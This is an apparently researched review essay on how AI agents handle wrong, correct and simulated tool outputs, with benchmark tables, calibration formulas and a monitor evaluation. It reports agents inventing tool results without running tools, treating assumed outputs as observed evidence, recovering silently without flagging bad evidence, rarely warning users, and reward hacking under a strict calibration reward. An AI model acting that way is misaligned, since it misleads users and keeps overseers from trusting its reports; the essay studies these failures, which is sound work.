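Across search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error warned the user about it. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of the search answers where it adopted an error. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the rate is 1.5%. The prompt required a short final answer on the last line and left room for a caveat above it, but didn't ask for one. Yang and colleagues also tested prompts that do. Without a warning, someone who reads only the answer can't tell whether the agent had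 doubts.

Agents also tend not to mention that a tool output was wrong when they recover from it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts from runs in which an agent had answered a multi-step question correctly. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the run continue with unaltered tool outputs. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of fault. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged, but in 54.8% of the judged runs, well over half of the recoveries, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed errors in fluent text.

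This recovery rate is much higher than the Seoul results would suggest, probably mainly because the fault occurred only once, whereas the search agents in Seoul kept meeting the same wrong answer. The agents had also already shown that they could solve these questions with the tools. Recovery varied by model, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94–98% of cases, depending on the fault, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

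Silent recovery is fine for the user who asked the question but worse for whoever maintains the tool, because the faulty output goes unreported and may mislead the next agent.

### Stopping at the first direct answer

In many tasks the agent has no relevant memory, so it can only check a wrong output against other documents. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks based on specially written records. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, though no record names it outright as the answer. The noisy version adds one document, a short trade-magazine review that says the supplier was Orison Fabrication.

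| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

The last column resembles an override rate, but the agent had shown only that it could find the answer in the records, not that it knew the answer beforehand.

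The agents seem to have stopped searching too soon. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45, though it found at least one truthful record every time. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, removing the need to search, GPT-5.4 got all 100 tasks right without the false document and 91 with it, so it could weigh the evidence once it had it. Early stopping doesn't explain every failure, though. In two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving evidence that refuted it.

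*DRNOISE* gives a simple model of how early stopping leads to wrong answers. In this model, refuting the false claim takes *m* further steps, and the agent stops before each one with probability *s*. It always answers correctly if it finishes the check and otherwise repeats the false claim, so it is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ. With five steps and a one in five chance of stopping before each, the agent is wrong 67% of the time. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops by choice.

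In the Seoul case, by contrast, agents made extra calls, probably because they often remembered something that contradicted the tool and so had a reason to check. Agents remember nothing about Brindle Components, so they probably treat a direct answer as the end of the task.

GPT-5.4 switched its answer less often when the false document looked suspicious. It switched on 54.3% of the tasks it had solved when the document was a hedged post on an anonymous forum, compared with 84.0% for the trade review and 82.7% for an official audit report. An instruction to verify evidence raised its score with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. More specific instructions to check summaries against records raised it to 64 or 67, but whoever wrote them knew what the trap was.

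A wider mix of faults does less damage. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on service tasks and factual questions, using a language model to add realistic faults to user requests and tool outputs while keeping every task solvable. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%, and faults in tool outputs hurt more than faults in requests. The most harmful tool faults were calls that failed outright. Because these are also the easiest to notice, the scores measure general fragility more than overreliance.

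### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested agents that sorted research papers into 40 subject classes after reading the title and the start of the abstract. The agents had access to a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the network of citations between papers. Among the Qwen2.5 models that could use the tool, agreement with its predictions rose with model size, from 0.60 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.97 at 3 billion and 0.98 at 7 billion.

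Almost all of that rise occurs between the two smallest models. The smallest also scored 12 to 28 percentage points below the network it was consulting, so its lower agreement seems to reflect weak ability more than good judgement about which outputs to reject. Two other models with 7 billion parameters, one Mistral and one OLMo, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time. The prompt told every agent to consult its tools before answering, and larger models may have agreed more often because they were better at using the results.

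The Seoul results suggest the opposite. These are the override rates for plausible errors in five pairs of related models, with the smaller model's rate first.

| Smaller and larger model | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B and 235B | 75.2%, 66.4% | 21.5%, 21.4% | 52.2%, 34.0% |
| The same two in reasoning mode | 38.5%, 44.1% | 24.0%, 22.7% | 37.0%, 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B and 31B | 69.8%, 48.6% | 49.0%, 14.1% | 14.9%, 14.9% |
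| GPT-5.4 nano and mini | 76.4%, 66.0% | 31.3%, 19.1% | 60.2%, 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 74.9%, 69.6% | 33.0%, 14.4% | 55.5%, 59.2% |

The larger model has the lower rate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. Both findings can be true, because agreement counts correct outputs that the agent followed, while the override rate counts only errors. A model can get better at both using a tool and spotting the tool's mistakes. Wang and Vemuri's result may hold for very small models that know little about the task, but it is poor evidence that frontier models defer more.

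The effect of a reasoning mode is less clear. With it on, both Qwen3 models adopted plausible errors less often in all three Seoul tasks. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models often build elaborate justifications for bad data. But their scores for faulty tools on one set of service tasks suggest a modest benefit. Of seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five kept a larger share of their score with reasoning on, while two Gemini models kept a slightly smaller share. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.48 without reasoning and from 0.73 to 0.57 with it.

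### When agreement is reasonable

Agreeing with a tool 98% of the time is not a mistake if the tool is much better than the agent, as Wang and Vemuri's network was. They grouped the papers by how many of each paper's neighbours in the citation network shared its class. The 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy in each group was as follows.

| Neighbours in the same class | Agent alone | Network alone | Agent with network | Best answer chosen with hindsight |
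|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 30–70% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 70% or more | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The Mistral and OLMo agents, which followed the network less, scored 0.32 and 0.36 on papers where the network alone scored 0.49.

The difference between the last two columns, 12 to 22 percentage points, overstates the loss from deference, although Wang and Vemuri use it to measure that loss. The last column shows the result of choosing the best answer for each paper by looking at the correct one, which no agent can do. Some of the answers can also come from a separate agent with a tool that the agent with the network did not have, a lookup of the neighbouring papers' classes.

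Their follow-up supports a much lower figure. They tried to predict which answer to trust from four signals, such as the network's stated confidence. Their best methods recovered only about 3 to 6 points of an average gap of 17.5. Most of the supposed loss therefore came from the agent's lack of information. In 83% of cases, the agent made a single call and never looked at a score meant to flag papers on which the network was likely to be wrong. That score might have helped, but it was not among the four signals, so its value is unknown.

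The same reasoning applies to the Seoul override rates. A model that gets a question right in two of three attempts may be far from certain, and may be right to defer to a search tool that is usually accurate. A code executor is almost never wrong in ordinary use, so trusting it is a good habit even for an agent that can do the sum itself. Some of the 56.4% and 33.5% therefore reflects a sensible policy, tested in a setting where the tool always fails. It is much harder to defend an agent that names "11" as chancellor, or one that works out the right number and then reports the wrong one without a warning.

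## Correct outputs ignored, and confidence that does not match reliability

Agents also make the opposite mistake of disregarding correct tool outputs. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that this is common in models that solve maths problems by writing and running Python code. One problem asks for *a*², where *a* is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The model's program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model got 18 from its own reasoning and gave that as its answer.

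### Correct results left unused

Xu and colleagues had a language model audit more than 32,000 solutions. Given each solution and the correct answer, the auditor judged whether the solving model's reasoning contradicted the result of its code and, if so, which of the two the solving model had followed. Between 40% and 60% of the solutions with wrong answers contained a contradiction, and in over half of those contradictions, the solving model followed its reasoning.

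A contradiction doesn't prove that the tool was right, because the program may have had a bug. So the researchers also counted the wrong answers given after the code had returned the correct result, which they call "Tool Ignored" errors. These made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets. For a model that solves 55% of the problems, 15% of the errors would be about 7% of all problems.

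These figures depend on the auditing model's judgement, and Xu and colleagues don't report comparing it with human readers' judgement. The audit also checked only whether the code's result was correct, so it may have counted some cases in which the tested model accepted the result but copied it wrongly.

### How agents can trust tools too much and too little

The conflict figures come only from wrong answers, which partly explains why they show models siding with themselves in most conflicts, while the agents in the Seoul study often repeated planted errors. Suppose a model's reasoning and its tool disagree on 100 problems, the tool is right on 90 and the reasoning on 10, and the model follows the tool 80% of the time in both groups. The model would then give 26 wrong answers, 18 of them from following its own reasoning.

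| | Model follows the tool | Model follows its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (90 problems) | 72 correct answers | 18 wrong answers |
| Reasoning is right (10 problems) | 8 wrong answers | 2 correct answers |

Of the model's 26 wrong answers, 18 (69%) came from rejecting the tool's output, even though the model followed the tool four times out of five. When a tool is usually right, most wrong answers in conflicts between the model and the tool come from ignoring the tool. The Seoul study used a tool that was wrong every time, so it could only detect the opposite mistake of trusting a wrong output.

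The errors also had different causes. In the maths tests, the code executor worked properly, so a wrong result usually meant the model had written the wrong program. A model that doubts such a result is doubting its own code, which is often sensible. In the Seoul experiment, the researchers changed the number after the program ran, which models have little reason to expect.

The models and prompts differed too. Xu and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to solve maths problems with code. These models reason at length alongside writing code, so they often have a competing answer by the time the result arrives. The prompt for the two SimpleTIR models includes the line "you can choose to believe or not believe it" about the code's result. In the Seoul study, the prompt included an instruction to use the executor.

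Neither study measures how often an agent rejects a correct output, which is the natural counterpart to the adoption rate.

### Scoring the model's confidence in its code

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), needs no retraining. A separate program steps in whenever the model runs code:

1. It watches the model's text for the marker that introduces a tool result, pauses the model there and extracts the code block.
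2. For each token in the code (a word or part of a word), it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate for that position.
3. It combines these probabilities into one confidence score, using their geometric mean.
4. It compares the score with a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.96.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, it adds a sentence to the model's reasoning saying "i should believe the code execution result". If not, the added sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its approach.

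Both sentences are in the first person, as if the model had written them itself. If *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the highest probabilities for the *n* tokens, the score is:

*C* = (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a block has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93, their product is 0.902. The block's score is the cube root of that product, 0.966, so the model should accept the result. If the third probability were 0.90, the score would be 0.956 and the model should rethink.

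The method assumes that a model writes code with lower confidence when the reasoning before it is weak. Xu and colleagues tested this with another model that grades reasoning, and that model's grades rose roughly in line with the confidence scores.

ATTC raised the average score of all eight models on five sets of maths problems.

| Model | Without ATTC | With ATTC | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
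| ToRL-7B | 54.8% | 60.0% | 5.2 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 55.5% | 61.2% | 5.7 |
| VerlTool-7B | 54.2% | 58.3% | 4.1 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3% | 61.3% | 5.0 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6% | 64.7% | 4.1 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0% | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1% | 55.2% | 4.1 |

The confidence score seems to contribute to these gains. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model accepted every result, accuracy fell significantly, so just telling the model to trust its tool would not have worked as well. Setting the threshold too high also hurt, but any value from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well. ATTC also saved some computation, because four of the models wrote 5% to 11% less text.

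The largest gain, 7.5 points for ReTool-32B, is less impressive than it looks because the averages give small tests the same weight as large ones. Much of the gain comes from two contests with 30 and 40 problems, where the model solved the equivalent of nine more problems in total. Its average gain on the other three sets was 3.8 points.

### What the score cannot detect

ATTC's score measures the model's confidence while writing the code and doesn't take the new result into account. If a broken executor returns 21 when the answer is 25, the score is the same as if it had returned 25. A model asked to add two numbers will write the code with near certainty, so ATTC will make it accept whatever the executor returns. In the Seoul test, ATTC would probably have made agents adopt more of the executor's errors.

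The score also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes confidently, such as using the wrong formula. Xu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it is sensitive to low probabilities, but a single low probability affects it less as the code gets longer. If 99 tokens in a 100-token block have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.5, the score is still 0.983, even though the uncertain token could be the number that determines the answer.

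Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, argues more broadly that existing methods for measuring an agent's uncertainty treat each step separately and ignore how confidence changes and compounds over a whole task. This criticism applies to ATTC, which scores one code block at a time. If each of ten steps independently had a 96% chance of being right, there would be only a 66% chance that all ten were.

Xu and colleagues leave search tools to future work. It isn't obvious how the method would apply to them, because a model's confidence in the wording of a query is a poor guide to whether the page it finds is accurate.

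### Stated confidence with search and with code

Users don't usually see token probabilities, but they may see verbalised confidence, the agent's own statement of how sure it is, such as "90%". *The Confidence Dichotomy* tests how tools affect verbalised confidence in three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The first had no tool, the second had a tool and a prompt to use it, and the third had also learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward.

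The researchers compared the three versions' average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, and the last three tests contain maths problems.

| Test and tool | Accuracy: no tool, prompted, trained | Confidence in wrong answers: no tool, prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% | 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 |
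| HotpotQA, search | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% | 0.86, 0.91, 0.97 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% | 0.97, 0.92, 0.87 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% | 0.97, 0.90, 0.88 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% | 0.97, 0.91, 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. But the trained code agent was still about 88% confident in its wrong answers, roughly the level at which the search tests started.

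The researchers attribute this to code producing visible errors, which a search usually doesn't. They add that an agent may treat searching as due diligence and become more confident whatever it finds. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the search agents answered factual questions, the code agents solved maths problems, and the two were trained differently.

The pattern fits the Seoul results, in which agents adopted plausible errors from search about twice as often as those from the code executor.

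### Expected calibration error

Confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. An agent that gets more questions right should also be more confident overall. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares stated confidence with accuracy across all answers. The researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

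ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 65% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. A perfectly calibrated agent would score 0.

Search looks less harmful by this measure. The study gives no ECE for the model without tools, but subtracting the model's accuracy from its confidence in wrong answers gives a rough estimate. On Natural Questions, this estimate is 0.88 − 0.155, or about 0.72, compared with a measured ECE of 0.53 for the trained search agent. On HotpotQA, the estimate is 0.67 and the search agent's measured ECE is 0.70. Search made the wrong answers sound more certain, but it didn't clearly worsen calibration overall, because the agent was right more often.

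The same estimate supports the claim that training a model to use code improves calibration. On MATH-500, the gap falls from about 0.34 to a measured 0.15. But merely prompting the model to use code probably made calibration worse, since it cut accuracy on MATH-500 by 15 percentage points and confidence by only about 6.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Training may cause some of the overconfidence. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a correct answer and ignores how sure the model was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* argues that such rewards don't penalise guessing and often harm calibration. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* explains that a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful reasoning.

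*The Confidence Dichotomy* compares several rewards for search agents that state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. One is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = outcome − λ(*q* − outcome)²

The weight λ sets how much calibration matters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses λ = 1, and the new study also tries λ = 1/3. It proposes a margin-separated reward, which is 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a correct answer and −β₂*q*² for a wrong one. The table shows each reward's value at the extremes, with both β weights set to 1 for illustration.

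| Reward | Correct, *q* = 0 | Correct, *q* = 1 | Wrong, *q* = 0 | Wrong, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Margin-separated | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

With λ = 1, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong answer given with zero confidence. This gives the agent little reason to attempt hard questions. If it has a 10% chance of being right and reports that confidence, its expected reward is 0.01, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. With λ = 1/3, the expected reward for the same attempt is 0.07.

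The results for Qwen2.5-3B show what this can do to accuracy. SimpleQA-verified is a set of 1,000 factual questions from outside the training data.

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
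| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The agent trained with λ = 1 was very well calibrated but got about half as many Natural Questions right. The researchers regard this as reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the intended task. With λ = 1, the larger Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on Natural Questions, but its accuracy on SimpleQA-verified fell from 40.7% to 24.4%.

For the 3B model, the other two calibration rewards cut ECE substantially without reducing accuracy. The margin-separated reward did slightly better, but when β₁ and β₂ both equal β, it is just the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. When β₁ and β₂ differ, the agent gets the most reward by stating a confidence other than its true chance of being right. Keeping λ below 1 is probably the important choice.

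Calibration training helped less on hard maths. With the margin-separated reward, the code agent's ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. After training, a correct AIME answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 55% of the time (chance is 50%), so a developer could hardly use those figures to decide which answers to check.

A low ECE also depends on the tool continuing to work as it did in the test. The SimpleQA-verified results above come from searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With live web search, the 3B agent trained on correctness alone got 76.2% of the questions right instead of 34.8%. Even if it had claimed to be certain of every answer, its ECE would have fallen from 0.61 to 0.24 without the agent getting any better at judging its own reliability. ECE can also rise when a good tool begins to fail silently. For example,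 an agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0, but if tool errors cut its accuracy to 50% and its reported confidence stays the same, its ECE rises to 0.4.

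## Simulated and invented results taken for real ones

An agent can trust a working tool the right amount and still go wrong when the output came from a stand-in for that tool, or from no tool at all. In each case below, an agent could confuse real and simulated results, but the outputs are useful for different purposes.

| Case | Example | What the output can support |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific simulator whose model someone has validated | A program that predicts how quickly a drug leaves the blood | Estimates of the real quantity, under conditions like those of the validation |
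| A stand-in for a tool during testing or training | A language model that plays a hospital's record system | Conclusions about how the agent uses the tool, but none about any patient |
| A result that the agent imagined and then cited | "No interactions found", with no such check in the log | No more than the agent's own memory supports |
| A real system that the agent takes for a simulation | A live appointment system that the agent assumes is a test copy | As much as any other output of that system |

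A validated simulator provides real evidence because its predictions have matched measurements. If the drug program has accurately predicted drug levels in adults' blood samples, an agent that enters the right dose and weight can use it to estimate the level in an adult patient. The same program provides much weaker evidence about a newborn. A stand-in record system's outputs don't depend on any real patient's condition, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1.

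### How stand-in tools produce their values

Developers use stand-ins for real tools because the real ones can be expensive or risky for an agent to practise on. For example, an agent that learns to send emails by trial and error will send some bad ones. The simplest stand-in returns the same text to every call. In ToolEmu (2024), a language model emulates the tools so that researchers can look for risky behaviour without causing real damage. Newer systems add rules, recordings of real tools or specialised training.

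Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, combine rules with language models. When an agent calls a tool inside Gecko:

1. Rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types.
2. A helper model checks that the arguments make sense. It rejects "Apple Inc.", for example, if the tool expects the stock symbol "AAPL".
3. The helper writes a reply in the tool's usual format, using the tool's description and a running summary of the task.
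4. The helper updates the summary. If the agent removes one apple from a cart of three, the summary now lists two.

After the agent finishes, a judge model decides whether it achieved the user's goal. If not, the agent can retry up to three times. Gecko then adds a successful plan to the user's request, and the agent does the task with real tools. On BFCLv3, a test of tool calling, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 75.6% to 81.1%. This is a sensible use of simulation, because the agent keeps the plan but gets its facts from the real tools. However, a plan can contain values as well as steps, so an invented reservation number could presumably still be passed as an argument in a later call.

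In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on recorded tool replies. They had a language model explore 993 real tools and saved every call and reply. Their simulator searches these recordings for the agent's call. If it finds no identical call, a language model picks a recorded reply, writes a new one based on similar recordings, or returns an error. It might write a new reply when the agent asks for output in CSV format and the recorded call asked for JSON. The table covers 124,765 calls by a small model at various stages of training.

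| What the agent received | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The recorded reply to an identical call | 33.1% |
| The recorded reply to a call that the language model judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| A reply that the language model wrote | 13.8% |
| An error message | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the replies, excluding errors, were exact copies of real ones. Of all calls, 51.5% received an exact copy. An error means only that the store held no equivalent call, so the real tool might well have answered.

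*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes models trained to predict what an environment will return. If *c* is the description of the environment, *o* an output and *a* an action, the model's prediction is:

*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ)

The model's training data include more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phone apps and other environments. How accurately it can predict an output depends on where that output comes from. It can work out the output of a short program from the code, but a search result depends on web pages it cannot see, so it has to rely on facts it learned in training. An agent that uses the model in place of a search engine therefore gets information from another model's memory, formatted as a search result.

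Developers can also tell the model what to return. One sample instruction describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, where a software installation must fail partway through. Another requires the model to leave the answer out of its search results. Such outputs are useful for training because they expose the agent to faults it would rarely meet otherwise, but they are deliberately false or incomplete.

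### Realistic behaviour and made-up facts

A simulated tool can closely copy a real tool's format and behaviour while returning made-up facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, recorded real calls to apps such as Instagram and the office platform Lark, including calls expected to fail. A language model then wrote programs that reproduce the apps' behaviour. If an agent adds an event to a calendar that doesn't exist, the program should return the same error as the real app. But the programs' data mix real social media posts with invented phone numbers and channel names. If a developer forgets to replace a simulated tool like this before launch, its made-up data can reach users, including patients.

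Fidelity figures for simulated tools mostly measure how the tools behave. Gecko's checks accepted every correct argument and caught every format error, but they caught only 63% to 71% of arguments with the wrong meaning, depending on the helper model. The tools' replies are harder to score because there is no single correct reply. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a judge model could still tell success from failure when tool outputs were simulated. They had the judge assess GPT-4o's attempts at multi-step tasks, whose outcomes they knew, with both real and simulated outputs.

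| Tool outputs | Successes that the judge recognised | Failures that the judge recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Simulated | 91.3% | 87.5% |

The loss of 5.4 points is small, so the simulated replies were usually good enough for judging a plan. The test doesn't show that the values in the replies were right, because a judge can confirm that an agent booked the cheapest flight on a list even if all the flights are fictional.

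Zhang and colleagues consider Gecko less suitable for tools that depend on hidden databases or fast-changing data, such as airline reservation systems. In their tests on airline and shop tasks, agents looked up information in the benchmark's actual databases, and Gecko simulated only the calls that would change something.

Recorded replies were accurate when recorded, but they can go out of date. One Firefly task asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first. The recorded years, 1994 and 1997, will stay correct, but a recorded share price may be wrong within minutes. Firefly favours the recording that each task's answer came from, so an agent can earn full marks for an old weather reading. It can still learn useful skills this way. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in Firefly improved from 49% to 63% on a separate set of retail tasks.

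### Checking answers by replaying the tools

Researchers who use simulated tools can find out exactly what any call should have returned. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used this to check 33,583 runs by 13 agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Most of these tools generate random values from each call's arguments, so the same weather request always returns the same temperature. An agent that misreports this temperature has made a mistake, even though the temperature is fictional.

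Gurram wrote a program, the validator, that works out from each question which calls the agent should make. It then checks four things:

- the agent ran the required tools
- the calls that ran had the right arguments
- any bookings, orders or deletions had the right effect
- the answer contains the required values, and the correct tool outputs support them

As a test of the method, Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls and got the same output every time.

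Earlier versions of the study compared answers with stored reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contain no temperature. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for words from the reference and 5.6% with the validator. The model called no tools in 94% of those runs.

Human readers can make the same mistake. Three annotators saw only the reference texts, and their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of 85 runs. The replayed outputs supported the validator in 16 of these and the annotators in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool. Only one person reviewed the disagreements, and Gurram developed the validator while looking at some of the same data, but the records confirm that the agent ran no tool in those eight runs.

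### One wrong argument

Gurram then measured how much damage a single wrong argument does. After an agent wrote its first tool call, a program changed one argument to a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London or a different patient's identifier. The agent could notice the change only from the result. Gurram compared each run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task.

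| Scoring method and runs | Errors without the change | Errors with it | Increase in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator, all 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Validator, 376 pairs in which the altered run had no rejected calls | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 (38.4 to 51.0) |
| Three language-model judges, all pairs | 67.2% | 69.7% | 2.5 (−0.2 to 5.6) |

The tools worked properly but were called with the wrong arguments. Agents rarely corrected this mistake. In 157 of the 286 cases where a correct answer became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The 44.7-point increase is a less reliable estimate of the causal effect, because Gurram selected those pairs based on what happened after the change.

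The language-model judges were given only the reference texts and marked most answers wrong in both conditions, so they missed most of the effect. Under word matching, measured errors even fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still contains words from the reference. Studies that score agents without using the true values may therefore underestimate the harm from a wrong tool output.

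The change raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate by only 2.9 points and Gemini-2.0-Flash's by 0.6, and both differences could be chance. But GPT-4o-mini ran no tool in 95 of its 175 altered runs, and Gemini ran none in 165, so a tool could not have misled them in those runs. This is a good reason to count adoption only among runs in which the agent has seen the wrong content.

### Results reported without a call

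The agents that ran no tool often reported results anyway. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its answer claimed a result or action that required a tool. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across the 13 models, seven of which appear here.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
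| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |

These figures are probably underestimates, because Gurram's rule missed about a third of the runs that a language-model judge flagged. The judge also flagged 96.4% of the runs that the rule flagged. By the judge's count, Gemini-2.0-Flash's rate was 65.5%. Gurram has not yet checked the rule's or the judge's counts against human labels.

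Much of the fabrication came from the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. The harness ended a run as soon as it found a final answer in the model's text, and nothing made the model stop writing after it requested a tool. Language models are good at continuing text, and a weather report naturally follows a weather request. A model could therefore write a request and a final answer in one go, and the harness would accept the answer without running the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call.

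The rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in function-calling format. Gurram expects developers could remove much of the problem by using that kind of format, stopping the model's output after each tool request, or rejecting a final answer that comes with an unexecuted request.

Simulated tools don't seem to cause models to fabricate results. In a pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The 95% interval for the difference, from −5.6 to 1.2 percentage points, is well within the 10-point margin Gurram set in advance. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools.

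In 23 of the 33 cases where the two runs differed, the model had made different decisions about calling a tool before any tool ran, so most of the differences were probably due to chance. The pilot used different tasks from the main study and didn't test altered arguments, so it can't show whether the 22-point increase would also occur with real tools.

### A monitor that did no better than chance

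Gurram also tested a simple monitor that reads the run's log and withholds suspicious answers. It gave up on a task after two tool errors, and withheld any answer with a number it could not find in the tool outputs. When Gurram scored GPT-4o-mini by word matching, the monitor cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same share at random would have cut wrong answers to 37.1%.

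The validator gave a worse result. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of 475 tasks, and in a comparison run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong. The agent was wrong on 70% of tasks overall, so 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of this shortfall may be noise, because two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of labels. The search for unsupported numbers also wrongly flagged numbered lists and parts of dates.

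The monitor could not detect the altered arguments either, because those calls ran normally. It also missed results invented without a call, since it had no tool outputs to compare them with. Searching the log for tool calls would work better for these invented results.

### Assumed outputs that become evidence

Sometimes an agent openly makes up a tool output and later treats it as real. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) found this in agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. The agents received a list of alerts and tools for exploring a map of the system, and had to name the three most likely causes and trace how each fault could have spread. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure, including "pretend tool output used as factual evidence". In the paper's example of this failure, the agent writes that it cannot call its tools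 and will assume that a log shows a refused connection. Its final answer then treats the assumed log as something it observed.

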